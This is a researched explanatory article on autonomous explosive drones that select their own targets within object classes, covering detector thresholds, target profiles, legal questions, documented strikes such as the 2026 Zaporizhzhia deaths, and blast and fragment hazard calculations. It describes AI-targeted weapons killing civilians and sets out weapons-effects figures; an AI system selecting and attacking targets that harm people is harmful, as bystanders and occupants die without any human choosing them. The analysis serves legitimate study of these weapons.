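# Unintended casualties from autonomous explosive drones limited to certain kinds of object

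## Target classes and how a drone applies them

The Saker Scout is a Ukrainian quadcopter that carries explosives and can, in one of its modes, find and attack a vehicle without a person approving the strike. It is one of a group of drones that choose their own targets but attack only certain kinds of object, such as tanks, trucks or fuel tanks. These attacks can still kill people who are in or next to the target, near the spot where a drone that missed comes down, or in or next to an object that the software misidentified.

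In October 2023 New Scientist reported that Ukraine was using the Saker Scout drone to attack autonomously, and called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Ukraine deploys AI-powered autonomous attack drone*, the drone can identify 64 types of military object and attacks objects such as tanks rather than people. Its explosions could still kill people without a human having ordered it to kill, though nobody had confirmed any casualties.

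It is less clear how much the drone had done on its own. Saker, its manufacturer, confirmed only a "small scale" test of the autonomous mode, and DroneXL (2023), drawing on a Forbes story from the same month, wrote that the mode had seen minimal use. According to Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artifiicial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat*, the Ukrainian defence ministry's announcement of 4 September 2023 described the Saker Scout as a reconnaissance drone whose software finds targets and sends their coordinates to a command post, with separate attack drones acting on them. This arrangement would allow a person to check a target before an attack, and DroneXL mentions pilots doing this.

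There is fair evidence that the company built an autonomous attack mode and that someone tried it, weak evidence on how often, and none on who was hurt. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?*, a trade report, went further and said the explosions were "almost certainly" killing Russian soldiers. That is a reasonable inference from the choice of target, since tanks and armoured personnel carriers have crews, but it does not document any particular death.

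### Autonomous weapons, classes and profiles

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense uses nearly these words, and so does *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies because the person who lays it does not choose who or what will set it off.

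That breadth bothers some scholars. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) keep a version of the standard definition as a base and propose adding terms as needed, including whether a system is anti-personnel (designed to attack people) or anti-materiel (designed to attack objects). In a footnote directly relevant to drones like the Saker Scout, they object to a definition from the United Nations talks on these weapons in Geneva, which covers systems "capable of" engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. They point out that many systems built to engage only materiel are capable of that too, for instance when debris from the target falls where people live. An anti-materiel weapon, in other words, is one that people do not trigger, but it can still hurt them.

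A target class is a kind of object, such as "truck", that the drone's users have set it to attack. To apply the class, the drone needs a target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), which Richard Moyes wrote for Article 36, a British organisation concerned with weapons policy, defines this as a pattern of sensor data "taken to represent a target". In Moyes's example, the designer of an anti-vehicle mine has vehicles in mind, but the mine responds to pressure, and anything that presses down with more than 150 kilograms will set it off. An anti-personnel mine might need only 10. Other weapons use heat, sound or radar signals. Each profile consists of what Article 36 (2019) calls proxy indicators, which are things a sensor can measure that stand in for the thing the user wants to hit.

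Moyes draws the profile and the intended targets as two overlapping circles. The weapon responds to anything that fits the profile, including things its users did not intend to hit, and does not respond to intended targets that fall outside it. A narrower profile tends to miss more intended targets, while a cruder one includes more unintended ones. One of his examples is a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. A commander may intend to hit enemy armour with it, but any civilian vehicles in the area also fit the profile, and the weapon will strike them even when it works as designed.

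Moyes also distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". An artillery crew fires at a place and time because someone believes, perhaps wrongly, that a particular target is there. A commander who launches a drone with the class "truck" has chosen a kind of object, a search area and a period of time, but no one has chosen a particular truck.

### Steering onto a target that a person chose

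Many of the drones that the press calls AI drones have only terminal guidance, software that steers them onto a target a human has already chosen. The pilot flies most of the way and locks on to a vehicle on the screen, and the software covers the last stretch, where jamming would otherwise cut the link. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot recalls a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and says it would have failed without such help. If the object was not a tank, that was the pilot's error. The ICRC accordingly does not count a system as an autonomous weapon merely because it can lock on to a pre-defined target.

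Terminal guidance appears to be much the more common of the two in Ukraine. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, concluded that these systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves, and that humans still make the engagement decisions. It also reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features of any kind in 2024, while the country built nearly 2 million drones that year.

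The two arrangements are hard to tell apart from outside. In both, a drone steers itself into a vehicle during the last few seconds, possibly using the same camera and chip. They differ in whether a person or the drone chose the vehicle, and the wreckage does not normally show which.

In a more extreme setting, the drone selects its own targets with almost no limit on their class. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. craigssmith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, says the claim matters because such drones would remove the last human step, but adds "if that account is accurate". According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans by its drones.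 On its face, that ban does not cover a drone limited to vehicles, even when there are people inside them.

### From image to attack

In a drone that searches with a camera, the detector applies the target class. The detector is software that finds objects in an image and gives each one a class and a score. CSIS describes target recognition as a sequence of detecting, classifying and tracking. Adding the score and the attack gives roughly the following sequence.

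1. The camera delivers a stream of images, often 30 or more a second.
2. The detector marks regions of an image that may contain an object. Each is a candidate.
3. It attaches a class label to the candidate, such as "truck", according to patterns it picked up in training from images that people had labelled.
4. It attaches a score, commonly between 0 and 1, for how strongly the candidate fits the label.
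5. The software checks whether the class is on the list of things to attack and whether the score exceeds the threshold, the score above which the drone treats a detection as a target.
6. If both hold, and the drone is still within whatever area and time its users set, it tracks the object, flies at it and explodes.

Suppose the target class is "truck" and the threshold is 0.80 (the numbers are invented). The drone targets a candidate labelled "truck" with a score of 0.91, but not one with a score of 0.62, even if that one really is a truck. It does not target a candidate labelled "car" with a score of 0.95, because "car" is not a target class. If the object that scored 0.91 is actually a bus with a tarpaulin over its roof, the drone attacks the bus, because no later step checks for mistakes.

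A score of 0.91 for a truck measures how well the image fits what the detector learned from its training examples. It is not necessarily a 91 percent chance that the object is a truck. Only testing under similar conditions can show how often detections with that score are correct. The section on misclassification covers how often they are wrong in practice. If users raise the threshold, the drone will attack fewer wrong objects but pass over more real targets. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

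*Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, describes how people and the machine divide the work. Before launch, people choose the criteria that define the target category, construct the profile and set the level of confidence that a match must reach. After launch, the machine gathers information, assesses the match and selects the individual object. Sari's example is the SPICE-250, an Israeli weapon that learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and compares them with what its seeker picks up in flight. He notes that it classifies objects by features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, and that it has to track the object from detection to strike. If someone climbs into a parked truck during that interval, the truck's shape stays the same and so, presumably, does its label.

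A drone does not necessarily attack every class its detector can recognise, but public descriptions blur the distinction. CSIS profiles a Ukrainian add-on module whose software can identify infantry, civilian automobiles, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. A class for civilian cars may well protect them, because the detector can then label a car as something other than an armoured vehicle, but it would also let a user make cars the target. Similarly, the Saker Scout's developers said it can recognise 64 types of object, but that figure does not show which types it is permitted to attack.

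### What "it attacks only vehicles" leaves open

A description like "it attacks only vehicles" runs together four questions that have separate answers:

- Is the object in the target class?
- Is it a military objective, that is, an object that may lawfully be attacked because of its military contribution and the advantage of destroying it?
- Who is in it or near it?
- What will the explosion do?

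The detector's output bears on class membership and on nothing else in the list. Even there it is an estimate.

Whether an object is a military objective depends on circumstances that an image of it may not show. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle can be a military objective while it is used for that purpose, but destroying it at other times is unlikely to offer any military advantage. It could look identical in both cases. The ICRC also warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks used by the enemy carries a high risk of striking similarly shaped trucks in which civilians are fleeing. In that case, the detector would have correctly identified the objects as trucks.

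A commander may be right that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but, as Sari observes, that does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a civilian vehicle such as an ice-cream van. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023), lawyers disagree about whether a whole class of targets can count as the "specific military objective" at which an attack must aim.

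The difficulty is smaller for tanks, armoured personnel carriers and military radars, which the ICRC calls military objectives by nature. Their contribution to the fighting varies little from hour to hour, and they look less like civilian objects. Correctly detecting a tank therefore nearly settles whether the object is a military objective, while correctly detecting a truck settles very little. The choice of class matters at least as much as the quality of the detector, and users make that choice before the drone takes off.

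Limiting a drone to certain kinds of object does little to protect people. A moving truck nearly always has a driver and a tank in action has a crew, so many classes of target will almost always have someone inside. Designers could add a class for people and have the drone turn away when it detects one nearby, which may spare some of those in the open. But an ordinary camera can't see people under a roof or behind armour. Even a correct label of "person" would not distinguish a gunner from a medic, a prisoner or a civilian whom soldiers had told to drive.

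The effects of the explosion depend on the charge, what the object contains and what surrounds it. The Saker Scout can carry about three kilograms of explosives. A fuel tank in an empty field and one against the wall of a house may get the same label and score, though the danger to people is quite different. A class label does not include a hazard radius, the measure safety planners use for this danger. It is the distance from an explosion within which a person faces a stated risk of death or injury.

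### Routes to casualties

A drone limited to certain objects can kill or injure people by five routes.

- It recognises the right object and hits it, and there are people inside.
- It recognises the right object and hits it, and the blast or fragments reach people nearby.
- It selects the right object and misses, and explodes among people somewhere else.
- The detector places an object outside the class in it (a false positive), and the drone attacks that.
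- The class itself takes in civilian objects, so the drone correctly recognises and hits a truck that belongs to a farmer.

Only false positives are failures of recognition, so a perfect detector would prevent only the deaths they cause. Better steering would reduce misses, which the ICRC likewise treats as a matter of the weapon's accuracy, separate from whether it selected the right object. Deaths of occupants and bystanders, and deaths that result from a badly chosen target class, can happen without any malfunction. A high accuracy figure for a drone's software, even if true, is therefore weak evidence about how many people its use will harm.

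The routes can combine, as when a detector mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle and the drone kills the people inside. A correct label would have saved them, so it makes sense to count their deaths under misclassification. If the drone's users had set it to attack buses, the same deaths would result from the choice of class.

From here on, an "unintended casualty" is a person killed or hurt by an attack directed at an object, whether or not anyone could foresee the harm. "Unintended" means only that the attack was aimed at the object, since a commander who sends a drone after a tank will often be glad if the enemy loses the crew too. Unmanned Airspace raises this as an objection to the alarm over the Saker Scout, arguing that any artillery shell kills soldiers whom nobody individually chose and that killing enemy personnel is part of the purpose of an attack.

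The objection is fair for enemy soldiers in a tank. Their deaths are an ordinary result of war, and autonomy does not make them more numerous or worse in kind. The objection is weaker when the people in the vehicle turn out to be civilians. Someone firing artillery considers a particular place first and can at least ask who is there, but when a drone selects its own target, any such check has to happen before anyone knows which vehicle it will select.

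For that reason, soldiers' deaths and civilians' deaths need separate counts. The military count needs a further distinction because some soldiers, like civilians, are protected persons, namely medics and those who are wounded or have surrendered. A truck carrying wounded men away from the front may have only soldiers aboard, none of whom is a lawful target except perhaps the driver.

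## Recorded attacks by drones that selected their own targets

The best-documented fatal attack by a drone that apparently selected its own target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Nearly all public knowledge of the drone's software comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, or from outlets that summarised it. There is much less evidence about the other recorded cases, most of which are Ukrainian tests.

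### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The drone was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing aircraft that Russia mass-produces. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage believe that operators sent it towards a particular petrol station and that it selected a target by itself near the end of the flight. Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks.

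The drone crashed before reaching any tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Reports from the day of the attack differ in several details. Шподарева (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, reported the emergency service's count that evening: two dead, a woman of 18 and a man of 41, and nine injured, including a boy of eight. Five of the injured were still in hospital, and Karpii may have been one of them. Ivan Fedorov, head of the regional administration, said the drone had hit the petrol station's grounds and damaged cars there. This doesn't quite match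 the account of a drone striking the wall of an apartment building, but both could be true if the building stands right beside the forecourt.

Ukrainian investigators identified the drone that killed the three people from among several possibilities. It was flying in a group of about six, and Цензор.НЕТ's *РФ від ранку атакує АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported that Russian forces had been attacking more than one petrol station in the city since that morning.

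### The evidence that the drone was autonomous

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the investigation by an independent Russian outlet, sets out why the Ukrainian experts think nobody was steering. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. (Some drones in this war trail a fibre-optic cable and so emit nothing either, but the reports mention no cable.)

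This is good evidence that the drone had no pilot, but much weaker evidence that it chose its own target, because a drone without any link can fly to a point that its operators fixed before launch. Armies have used weapons like that for decades, and this report does not count them as autonomous because they do not select their own targets.

Investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small commercial Nvidia computer for robotics and computer vision, inside the drones. Ukraine has found the same model in three other Russian weapons, including a cruise missile. The computer can run software that detects objects, but it can also handle navigation or terminal guidance, so its presence shows only that the drones could process images on board.

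The code is the most important evidence. The computers were not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said they could view both the terrain images that kept a drone on course and the code specifying which kinds of object it should recognise and attack. A drone flying to a fixed point does not need a list of objects to attack. A piloted drone might use such a list to help its pilot, but these drones had no link to a pilot. The list or the missing antenna alone could be explained without the drones selecting their own targets, but it is hard to explain both that way.

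It is hard to connect that code to the drone that killed three people. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two other drones, which had failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. The wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report, states that the Ukrainians read data from drones that did not explode on hitting the ground. Tom's Hardware writes that they read modules from this attack as well as from intact test drones. Both statements may be correct, since some of the drones in the attack failed to explode. But the claim that the fatal drone was looking for propane tanks could rest on code from another drone of the same type.

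The right code also would not show what happened in the last few seconds. The drone hit a building on its way in. It may already have detected a tank and been flying at it, as most of the reports assume, or it may still have been navigating towards the station with no target selected. In the second case, the three people died because an unpiloted aircraft failed to avoid a wall, and its ability to select targets played no part. To tell which case occurred, investigators would need a record of what the drone's detector had found before the crash, and none of the reports describes one.

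All the people who examined the wreckage appear to be Ukrainian, and Ukraine is at war with Russia, which it accuses of the attack. Outside confirmation is limited. Nvidia agreed that the photographs showed its product, which confirms the hardware but not how it was used. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. According to Tu.no, she also called the Nvidia chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, which is a more modest claim.

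Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he was "horrified by reports" of the deaths, according to The Straits Times' *UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones*. He was reacting to the press coverage, so his statement adds no evidence. Irtafax's *ООН закликала заборонити автономну зброю після повідомлень про російські ШІ-дрони в Україні*, a Ukrainian account of the same speech, notes that nobody has independently confirmed that a fully autonomous weapon carried out the strike, and that Reuters said it could not verify reports that Russia was using such drones.

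Before the three civilian deaths, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had described a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. He had previously seen that arrangement only on the V2U, another Russian drone, and thought it might mean Russia was developing an autonomous Molniya, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Meduza confirms that Ukraine had found such wreckage before 6 July. Beskrestnov is not neutral, but he did not produce the theory to explain the deaths. The Ukrainian account of the programme, in which test flights over Zaporizhzhia began in May after months of trials with the V2U, is also consistent.

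Russia was therefore very likely sending drones to Zaporizhzhia that could select their own targets, and one of them probably killed these three people. We can do little more than guess whether the drone had selected a propane tank by the time it hit the wall.

### Whether these deaths were unintended

If the Ukrainian account is right, the attack was directed at an object, and the three people were unintended casualties only in that narrow sense. The operators had chosen a civilian petrol station in a city, so even if the drone had worked perfectly, it would have exploded against a propane tank with staff and customers nearby.

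The operators also had good reason to know this. A month earlier, on 5 June, a Shahed-type drone had hit a petrol station in the village of Posad-Pokrovske in the Kherson region. Interfax-Ukraine's *Man injured in Kherson gas station strike dies* (2026) reports that the strike killed a 35-year-old employee and injured nine other people, and that an injured 61-year-old man died in hospital days later. On 9 July, three days after the Zaporizhzhia deaths, another drone set fire to a petrol station in the same city. *Occupiers attacked gas station in Zaporizhzhia* reports one dead and at least three injured. Neither report mentions a drone selecting its own target.

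These other attacks make it difficult to blame the deaths of 6 July on autonomy. Russian forces were attacking petrol stations with various drones, and people died there whether or not software chose the aim point. A human pilot might have steered round the apartment building, but would not necessarily have spared anyone. Many short-range drones send live video to the person flying them, and the UN's monitoring mission in Ukraine attributed at least 111 civilian deaths in July to short-range drones, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026).

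A station that supplies an army with fuel can be a military objective, but none of the reports mentions any such use of this one. They also include no statement from the operators, so it is unknown whether the operators wanted to destroy fuel, frighten the city or kill people. Most likely, civilian deaths were foreseeable and acceptable to whoever chose the site, and the miss determined which civilians died. Limiting the targets to propane tanks did not protect civilians here, because the tanks stood where people buy fuel.

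The UN mission recorded 437 civilian deaths from all weapons across Ukraine that month, including 27 in Zaporizhzhia. If its count includes all three victims, they account for one in nine of the recorded deaths in the city and less than one percent of those in the country. These three deaths come from one closely investigated strike, so they can't be used to estimate how many people such drones kill. Most drones explode, so investigators can't usually read their code.

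### The Ukrainian test of 2024

In June 2026, a defence industry figure told New Scientist about a test two years earlier in which Ukraine had apparently let drones kill without a pilot. Ukrainian forces sent out ten drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The drones had no video link, so nobody watched the attacks. Afterwards the Ukrainians found "a couple" of dead soldiers and a truck.

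It is tempting to infer that the drones recognised two soldiers and a truck, but the result fits several other explanations.

- The detector had a class for people, and the drones attacked the soldiers as targets.
- The drones attacked only the truck, and the soldiers were in it or beside it.
- A drone aimed at something else, missed, and exploded near the soldiers.
- The detector took some other object for a vehicle.
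- Something else killed the soldiers, such as artillery, before or after the drones arrived.

Video or a stored record of each detection, with its label and score, would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities. But the drones sent back no video, and an explosion tends to destroy whatever a drone has stored. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read code only because some of the Russian drones failed to explode.

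If each soldier and the truck accounted for one drone, the fate of about seven of the ten is also unknown. They may have crashed or run out of power without finding anything, or hit objects that nobody went to look at. Inspecting the ground afterwards finds the hits that are easy to locate and explain, so it provides very little evidence about mistakes.

The drones' targeting settings are also uncertain. Irtafax, describing the disclosures of June 2026, reports experiments with drones that could search for and attack set categories of military target without contact with an operator. It adds that developers placed some of them near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in eastern Ukraine. A drone that attacks set categories is different from one that attacks anything in an area. If the categories included people, the soldiers were the targets. If they included only vehicles, the soldiers were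 casualties of an attack on an object, and this would be the earliest known case of the kind. The two descriptions may refer to different tests.

There may be a second source for the deaths. Tom's Hardware reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister (not the regional head in Zaporizhzhia), told the New York Times about Ukraine's own autonomous system. In the same sentence, Tom's Hardware adds that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. It is unclear whether Fedorov was also the source for that. If he was, he has backed the industry figure's claim that the drones killed people, but not any claim about what they recognised.

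### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Fedorov said that Ukraine had been testing a fully autonomous system in recent months against fuel storage and military equipment in Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. Meduza describes these as tests of AI systems that select targets independently. Türk referred in his September speech to reports that Ukraine had "field-tested such weapons".

A former minister is a fairly good source on whether his own country's programme existed, and he had little to gain from inventing a practice that the UN would soon condemn. He is a much weaker source on its results. The reports don't give the number of strikes, the hit rate, or any account of how anyone checked what the drones had selected.

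Meduza notes that nobody had reported any deaths from these attacks, but that is weak evidence that they killed nobody. Fuel depots have workers, and military equipment often has a crew or mechanics close by. The people best placed to know about casualties are in territory that Russia controls. Frontliner reports that the UN mission finds it increasingly hard to verify harm to civilians there and believes the true numbers could be significantly higher than its own. Russia may also prefer not to publicise its military losses.

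Both sides have reportedly used this technology against fuel sites, one in Zaporizhzhia and the other in Crimea. The Zaporizhzhia case involved a filling station used by civilians. Fedorov's description of the Crimean targets, "fuel storage", could cover anything from a military depot to a commercial one. Without the locations, it is impossible to judge how many civilians the tests put at risk.

### The Hornet strikes

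In 2026 Ukraine also used Hornet drones against Russian supply vehicles. These strikes belong in this section only if the drones selected the vehicles themselves.

Nobody has shown that a Hornet selected its own target, and video of a drone flying into a truck cannot show whether the drone or a person chose it. The general pattern in Ukraine suggests that a person did, according to both the CSIS study and Meduza, which writes that both armies had until then used machine vision at scale only for terminal guidance. It is therefore reasonable to presume that a person selects or confirms a Hornet's targets, but this is inferred from other drones, and direct evidence about the Hornet could overturn it.

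None of these strikes is confirmed to have hit a civilian vehicle, but the evidence is too weak to rule it out. "Supply vehicle" describes what a truck was doing, and the description usually comes from the side that destroyed it. A burnt-out truck on a road behind Russian lines might have carried shells or groceries. If a person confirmed each target, any mistake about the cargo was that person's, and the strikes would not be evidence of how well a Hornet distinguishes military trucks from civilian ones.

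### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Claims that an autonomous drone has killed for the first time date back to at least 2021. That year, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya described fighting in 2020 in which forces allied with the Tripoli government pursued commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, among the pursuing forces' weapons and called it a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator.

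Many news outlets took this as a report of the first killing by a "killer robot". The panel had described the drone's capabilities, but it gave no evidence that a Kargu-2 had selected its own target in this fighting and did not attribute any particular death to one. STM, the manufacturer, denied that the drone selects and attacks targets without an operator.

### How strong each case is

Whether a drone selected its own target and whether anyone died are separate questions, and the cases rank differently on each.

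| Case | Who says so | What somebody saw | What they inferred | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian officers, experts and forensic investigators, through the New York Times | Three dead civilians; drones without antennas; computers with readable code, two of which reporters photographed in other drones | That the fatal drone ran the same code and was heading for a propane tank | Deaths certain; autonomy probable; chosen target uncertain |
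| Ukrainian test, 2024 | A senior figure in the defence industry; possibly a former minister | "A couple" of dead soldiers and a truck, after the event | That the drones had found and attacked them | Autonomy plausible; deaths plausible; what the drones recognised unknown |
| Crimea, 2026 | Mykhailo Fedorov, former defence minister | Nothing that outsiders have been able to check | That the system selected its targets as designed | Tests probable; results and casualties unknown |
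| Hornet strikes, 2026 | Ukraine, as the attacking side | Strikes on supply vehicles | That software chose the vehicles, if anyone claims this | Strikes likely; autonomy not shown |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | A UN panel of experts; the manufacturer disputes it | Use of the drone in the conflict | That it attacked without an operator | Use likely; autonomy and deaths not shown |

The Saker Scout, whose maker confirmed only a small test of its autonomous mode, gets roughly the same grade as the Crimea tests. Zaporizhzhia is the only case with named victims, physical evidence and an explanation of how the drone came to explode where it did. The grade for Zaporizhzhia could still rise or fall. If the computer from the fatal drone survived, Ukraine could let foreign specialists examine it, and they might be able to tell whether the drone had found a tank before it hit the wall.

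## Deaths from blast, fragments and missed targets

The number of people outside the target that a drone kills or injures depends on the size and location of the explosion and on who is nearby. The Insider reports that in Zaporizhzhia, the explosion happened near a building that stood between the drone and the petrol station.

### How an explosion injures people

Doctors classify blast injuries by what causes them. *Getting on the Same Page*, a paper on terminology for blast research, gives five groups:

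- Primary injuries come from the pressure wave passing into the body.
- Secondary injuries come from flying objects, both pieces of the weapon and debris from its surroundings.
- Tertiary injuries happen when the blast throws a person against something hard, or a building collapses on them.
- Quaternary injuries are burns and poisoning from heat, smoke and fumes.
- Quinary injuries come from contamination, such as bacteria, fuel or metal in a wound.

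The pressure wave starts when the explosive turns into hot gas, which pushes the surrounding air outwards faster than sound. It does most harm to organs that contain air, such as the ears, lungs and gut. *Explosive weapon effects* (2017), a study by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, gives about 250 kilopascals of extra pressure as the point where lung injury becomes possible, and 500 as the point where the chance of a serious one is 50 percent. It also lists houses collapsing at 21 kilopascals and widespread deaths at about 35. Many people therefore die at pressures their lungs would survive, because walls fall on them, debris hits them or the wind throws them. The lower figures probably overstate what a small drone does, because damage also depends on how long the pressure lasts, and the pressure from a small charge lasts less time.

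In the open, fragments cause most injuries. *Burn Injury and Explosions*, an Australian review, calls fragment and debris wounds the most common reason for hospital treatment after a blast. Much of the debris doesn't come from the weapon. When a bomb hit the Khobar Towers housing complex in Saudi Arabia in 1996, 95 percent of the survivors had fragment injuries, and glass caused 88 percent of those.

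People who run indoors or into a vehicle get some protection from fragments, but walls reflect the pressure wave back at them. GICHD cites an Israeli comparison in which bombings killed 8 percent of those affected in open spaces and 49 percent of those affected in enclosed ones. Those bombs were improvised and many exploded inside buses, so the gap may differ for a drone that explodes outside. Still, in January 2015 a rocket that landed about 10 metres from a bus at Volnovakha, in eastern Ukraine, killed 12 people and injured 17. A bus waiting behind a truck targeted by a drone would be about as close to the explosion.

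There is little medical evidence specifically on drones. *Drone-Induced Midfacial Blast Injuries*, a study of patients from the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, describes blast, fragment and heat injuries in the same person. *The Evolution of Terrorism‐Related Injuries in the Sahel* reports that drones injure the head, neck and arms more than roadside bombs do, which mostly injure the legs and pelvis. But many of these patients were presumably the drones' targets, and someone standing 15 metres from a targeted truck may have quite different wounds.

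### How far the danger reaches

The pressure wave follows a simple rule, which engineers call Hopkinson-Cranz scaling. For explosions of the same kind, the distance at which the pressure has dropped to a given level grows with the cube root of the charge:

distance₂ / distance₁ = (charge₂ / charge₁)^(1/3)

Eight times the charge therefore doubles the distance. This is roughly because the energy spreads through a volume of air, and a sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume. Halving the charge shortens the distance by only about a fifth, so using a smaller warhead helps, but less than one might expect.

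This rule does not apply to fragments, which are solid objects and slow down much more gradually than the pressure drops. How far each fragment flies depends on its weight, shape and starting speed, and the number of fragments depends on what surrounded the explosive. According to GICHD, one common artillery shell can cause pressure injuries out to about 40 metres and fragment injuries out to 550 metres.

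A US Army table in the same study gives the distance at which dangerous fragments thin out to about one per 56 square metres. This distance is 87 metres for 0.45 kilograms of explosive and 142 metres for ten times as much, where the cube-root rule would predict 187. For larger charges, the rule's prediction is too low. The distance rises from 197 metres for about 45 kilograms to 304 metres for about 114 kilograms, where the rule would predict 267.

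For small drones the first of these comparisons matters more. Cutting the charge to a tenth reduces the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure to 46 percent of its original value, but it reduces the fragment distance in the army's table only to 61 percent. Anyone who calculated a safe distance from the blast alone would set it too short and underestimate how much danger remains with a smaller charge.

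Even a weapon made to pierce armour can harm people near its target, because only part of its force goes into the armour. The explosive also sends a pressure wave in every direction and breaks up its casing, and the vehicle it hits throws off metal and glass. According to GICHD, most modern tank ammunition is dual-purpose, designed to produce fragments that injure people as well as to destroy vehicles.

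### When the target burns or explodes

So far this counts only the drone's own charge. A target that holds fuel or ammunition can add a second explosion.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone with 3 kilograms of explosive hits a truck whose ammunition contains 3,000 kilograms, and all of it explodes at once. The truck's load is 1,000 times the drone's charge, so a given blast pressure extends ten times as far and covers a hundred times the area. Real loads often explode piece by piece, which makes each explosion smaller but can scatter live ammunition and keep rescuers away.

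Fuel more often causes a fire. The heat of the drone's own explosion is brief and local, but burning fragments can travel much further and set other things alight. Other contents can be more dangerous than fuel. In January 2015, shells and rockets damaged a water treatment plant in Mosul, Iraq, and released a cloud of chlorine that killed an unknown number of people. An attacker who knew only that the target was a building or a storage tank would not have foreseen the chlorine release.

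Hospital records can understate deaths by fire. *Beirut Ammonium Nitrate Blast*, a review of the 2020 port explosion, found few burns among the patients and assumes that most people with burns had died before reaching hospital. The Beirut explosion was far larger than that of any fuel truck, but hospital records could miss deaths in the same way after a smaller fire.

If a drone is set to attack fuel tanks, the fire may be more dangerous than the drone's explosive charge. The user presumably chose fuel tanks because their contents burn, so it would be odd to treat the fire as an accident. A hazard radius based only on the charge would be much too small.

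### One correct detection in three places

The number of people an explosion is likely to hurt is roughly

people per square metre × area of the hazard circle × chance of injury inside it.

A hypothetical drone has a hazard radius of 15 metres, which gives a hazard area of π × 15², or about 707 square metres. It correctly detects a truck, gives the detection a score of 0.91, and hits the truck. The table shows what happens if the truck is on an empty road, at a busy petrol station or beside a crowd. It excludes people inside the truck.

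| Where the truck is | People per square metre | People in the circle | Hurt if the chance is 20% | Hurt if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.0001 | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| Busy petrol station | 0.01 | 7 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Crowd | 0.1 | 71 | 14 | 35 |

A result of 0.035 means one person hurt in about 28 such strikes, while a single strike beside the crowd hurts 35. The harm differs by a factor of 1,000 even though the detection is the same, whereas the uncertainty about the chance of injury changes it by a factor of only 2.5. If the true radius were 30 metres, every number of people in the table would be four times as large, because the area grows with the square of the radius.

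The invented values are fairly close to real ones. GICHD gives a lethal area of 700 square metres for a common artillery rocket, equal to a circle with a radius of about 15 metres. The rocket has a 36 percent chance of incapacitating a person at that distance and a 17 percent chance at 20 metres, so people outside the circle are also at risk. The rocket holds about twice as much explosive as the Saker Scout can carry.

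A closer match in size is the mortar round that hit the Markale market in Sarajevo on 5 February 1994. Rounds of that calibre hold roughly 2 to 2.6 kilograms of explosive, a little less than the drone's maximum, and this one killed 68 people and injured about 144. The market covered about 1,000 square metres, so there was at least one person to every five square metres, twice the density of the invented crowd. GICHD calls this an unusual result for a single round and puts it down partly to the tall buildings around the market. It does show what a charge of this size can do in the wrong place. (A drone's charge may produce fewer fragments than a mortar round, depending on how it is built.)

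The calculation assumes that people are spread evenly and that nothing shields them, and neither is quite true. A more serious problem is that the density figure may be an average over the whole search area. A commander who sends a drone to search one square kilometre with 100 people in it might calculate a density of 0.0001 per square metre, the same as for the empty road. But fuel trucks go to petrol stations, where people also gather. If seven of the 100 are standing round the truck when the drone finds it, the average understates the density there by a factor of 100.

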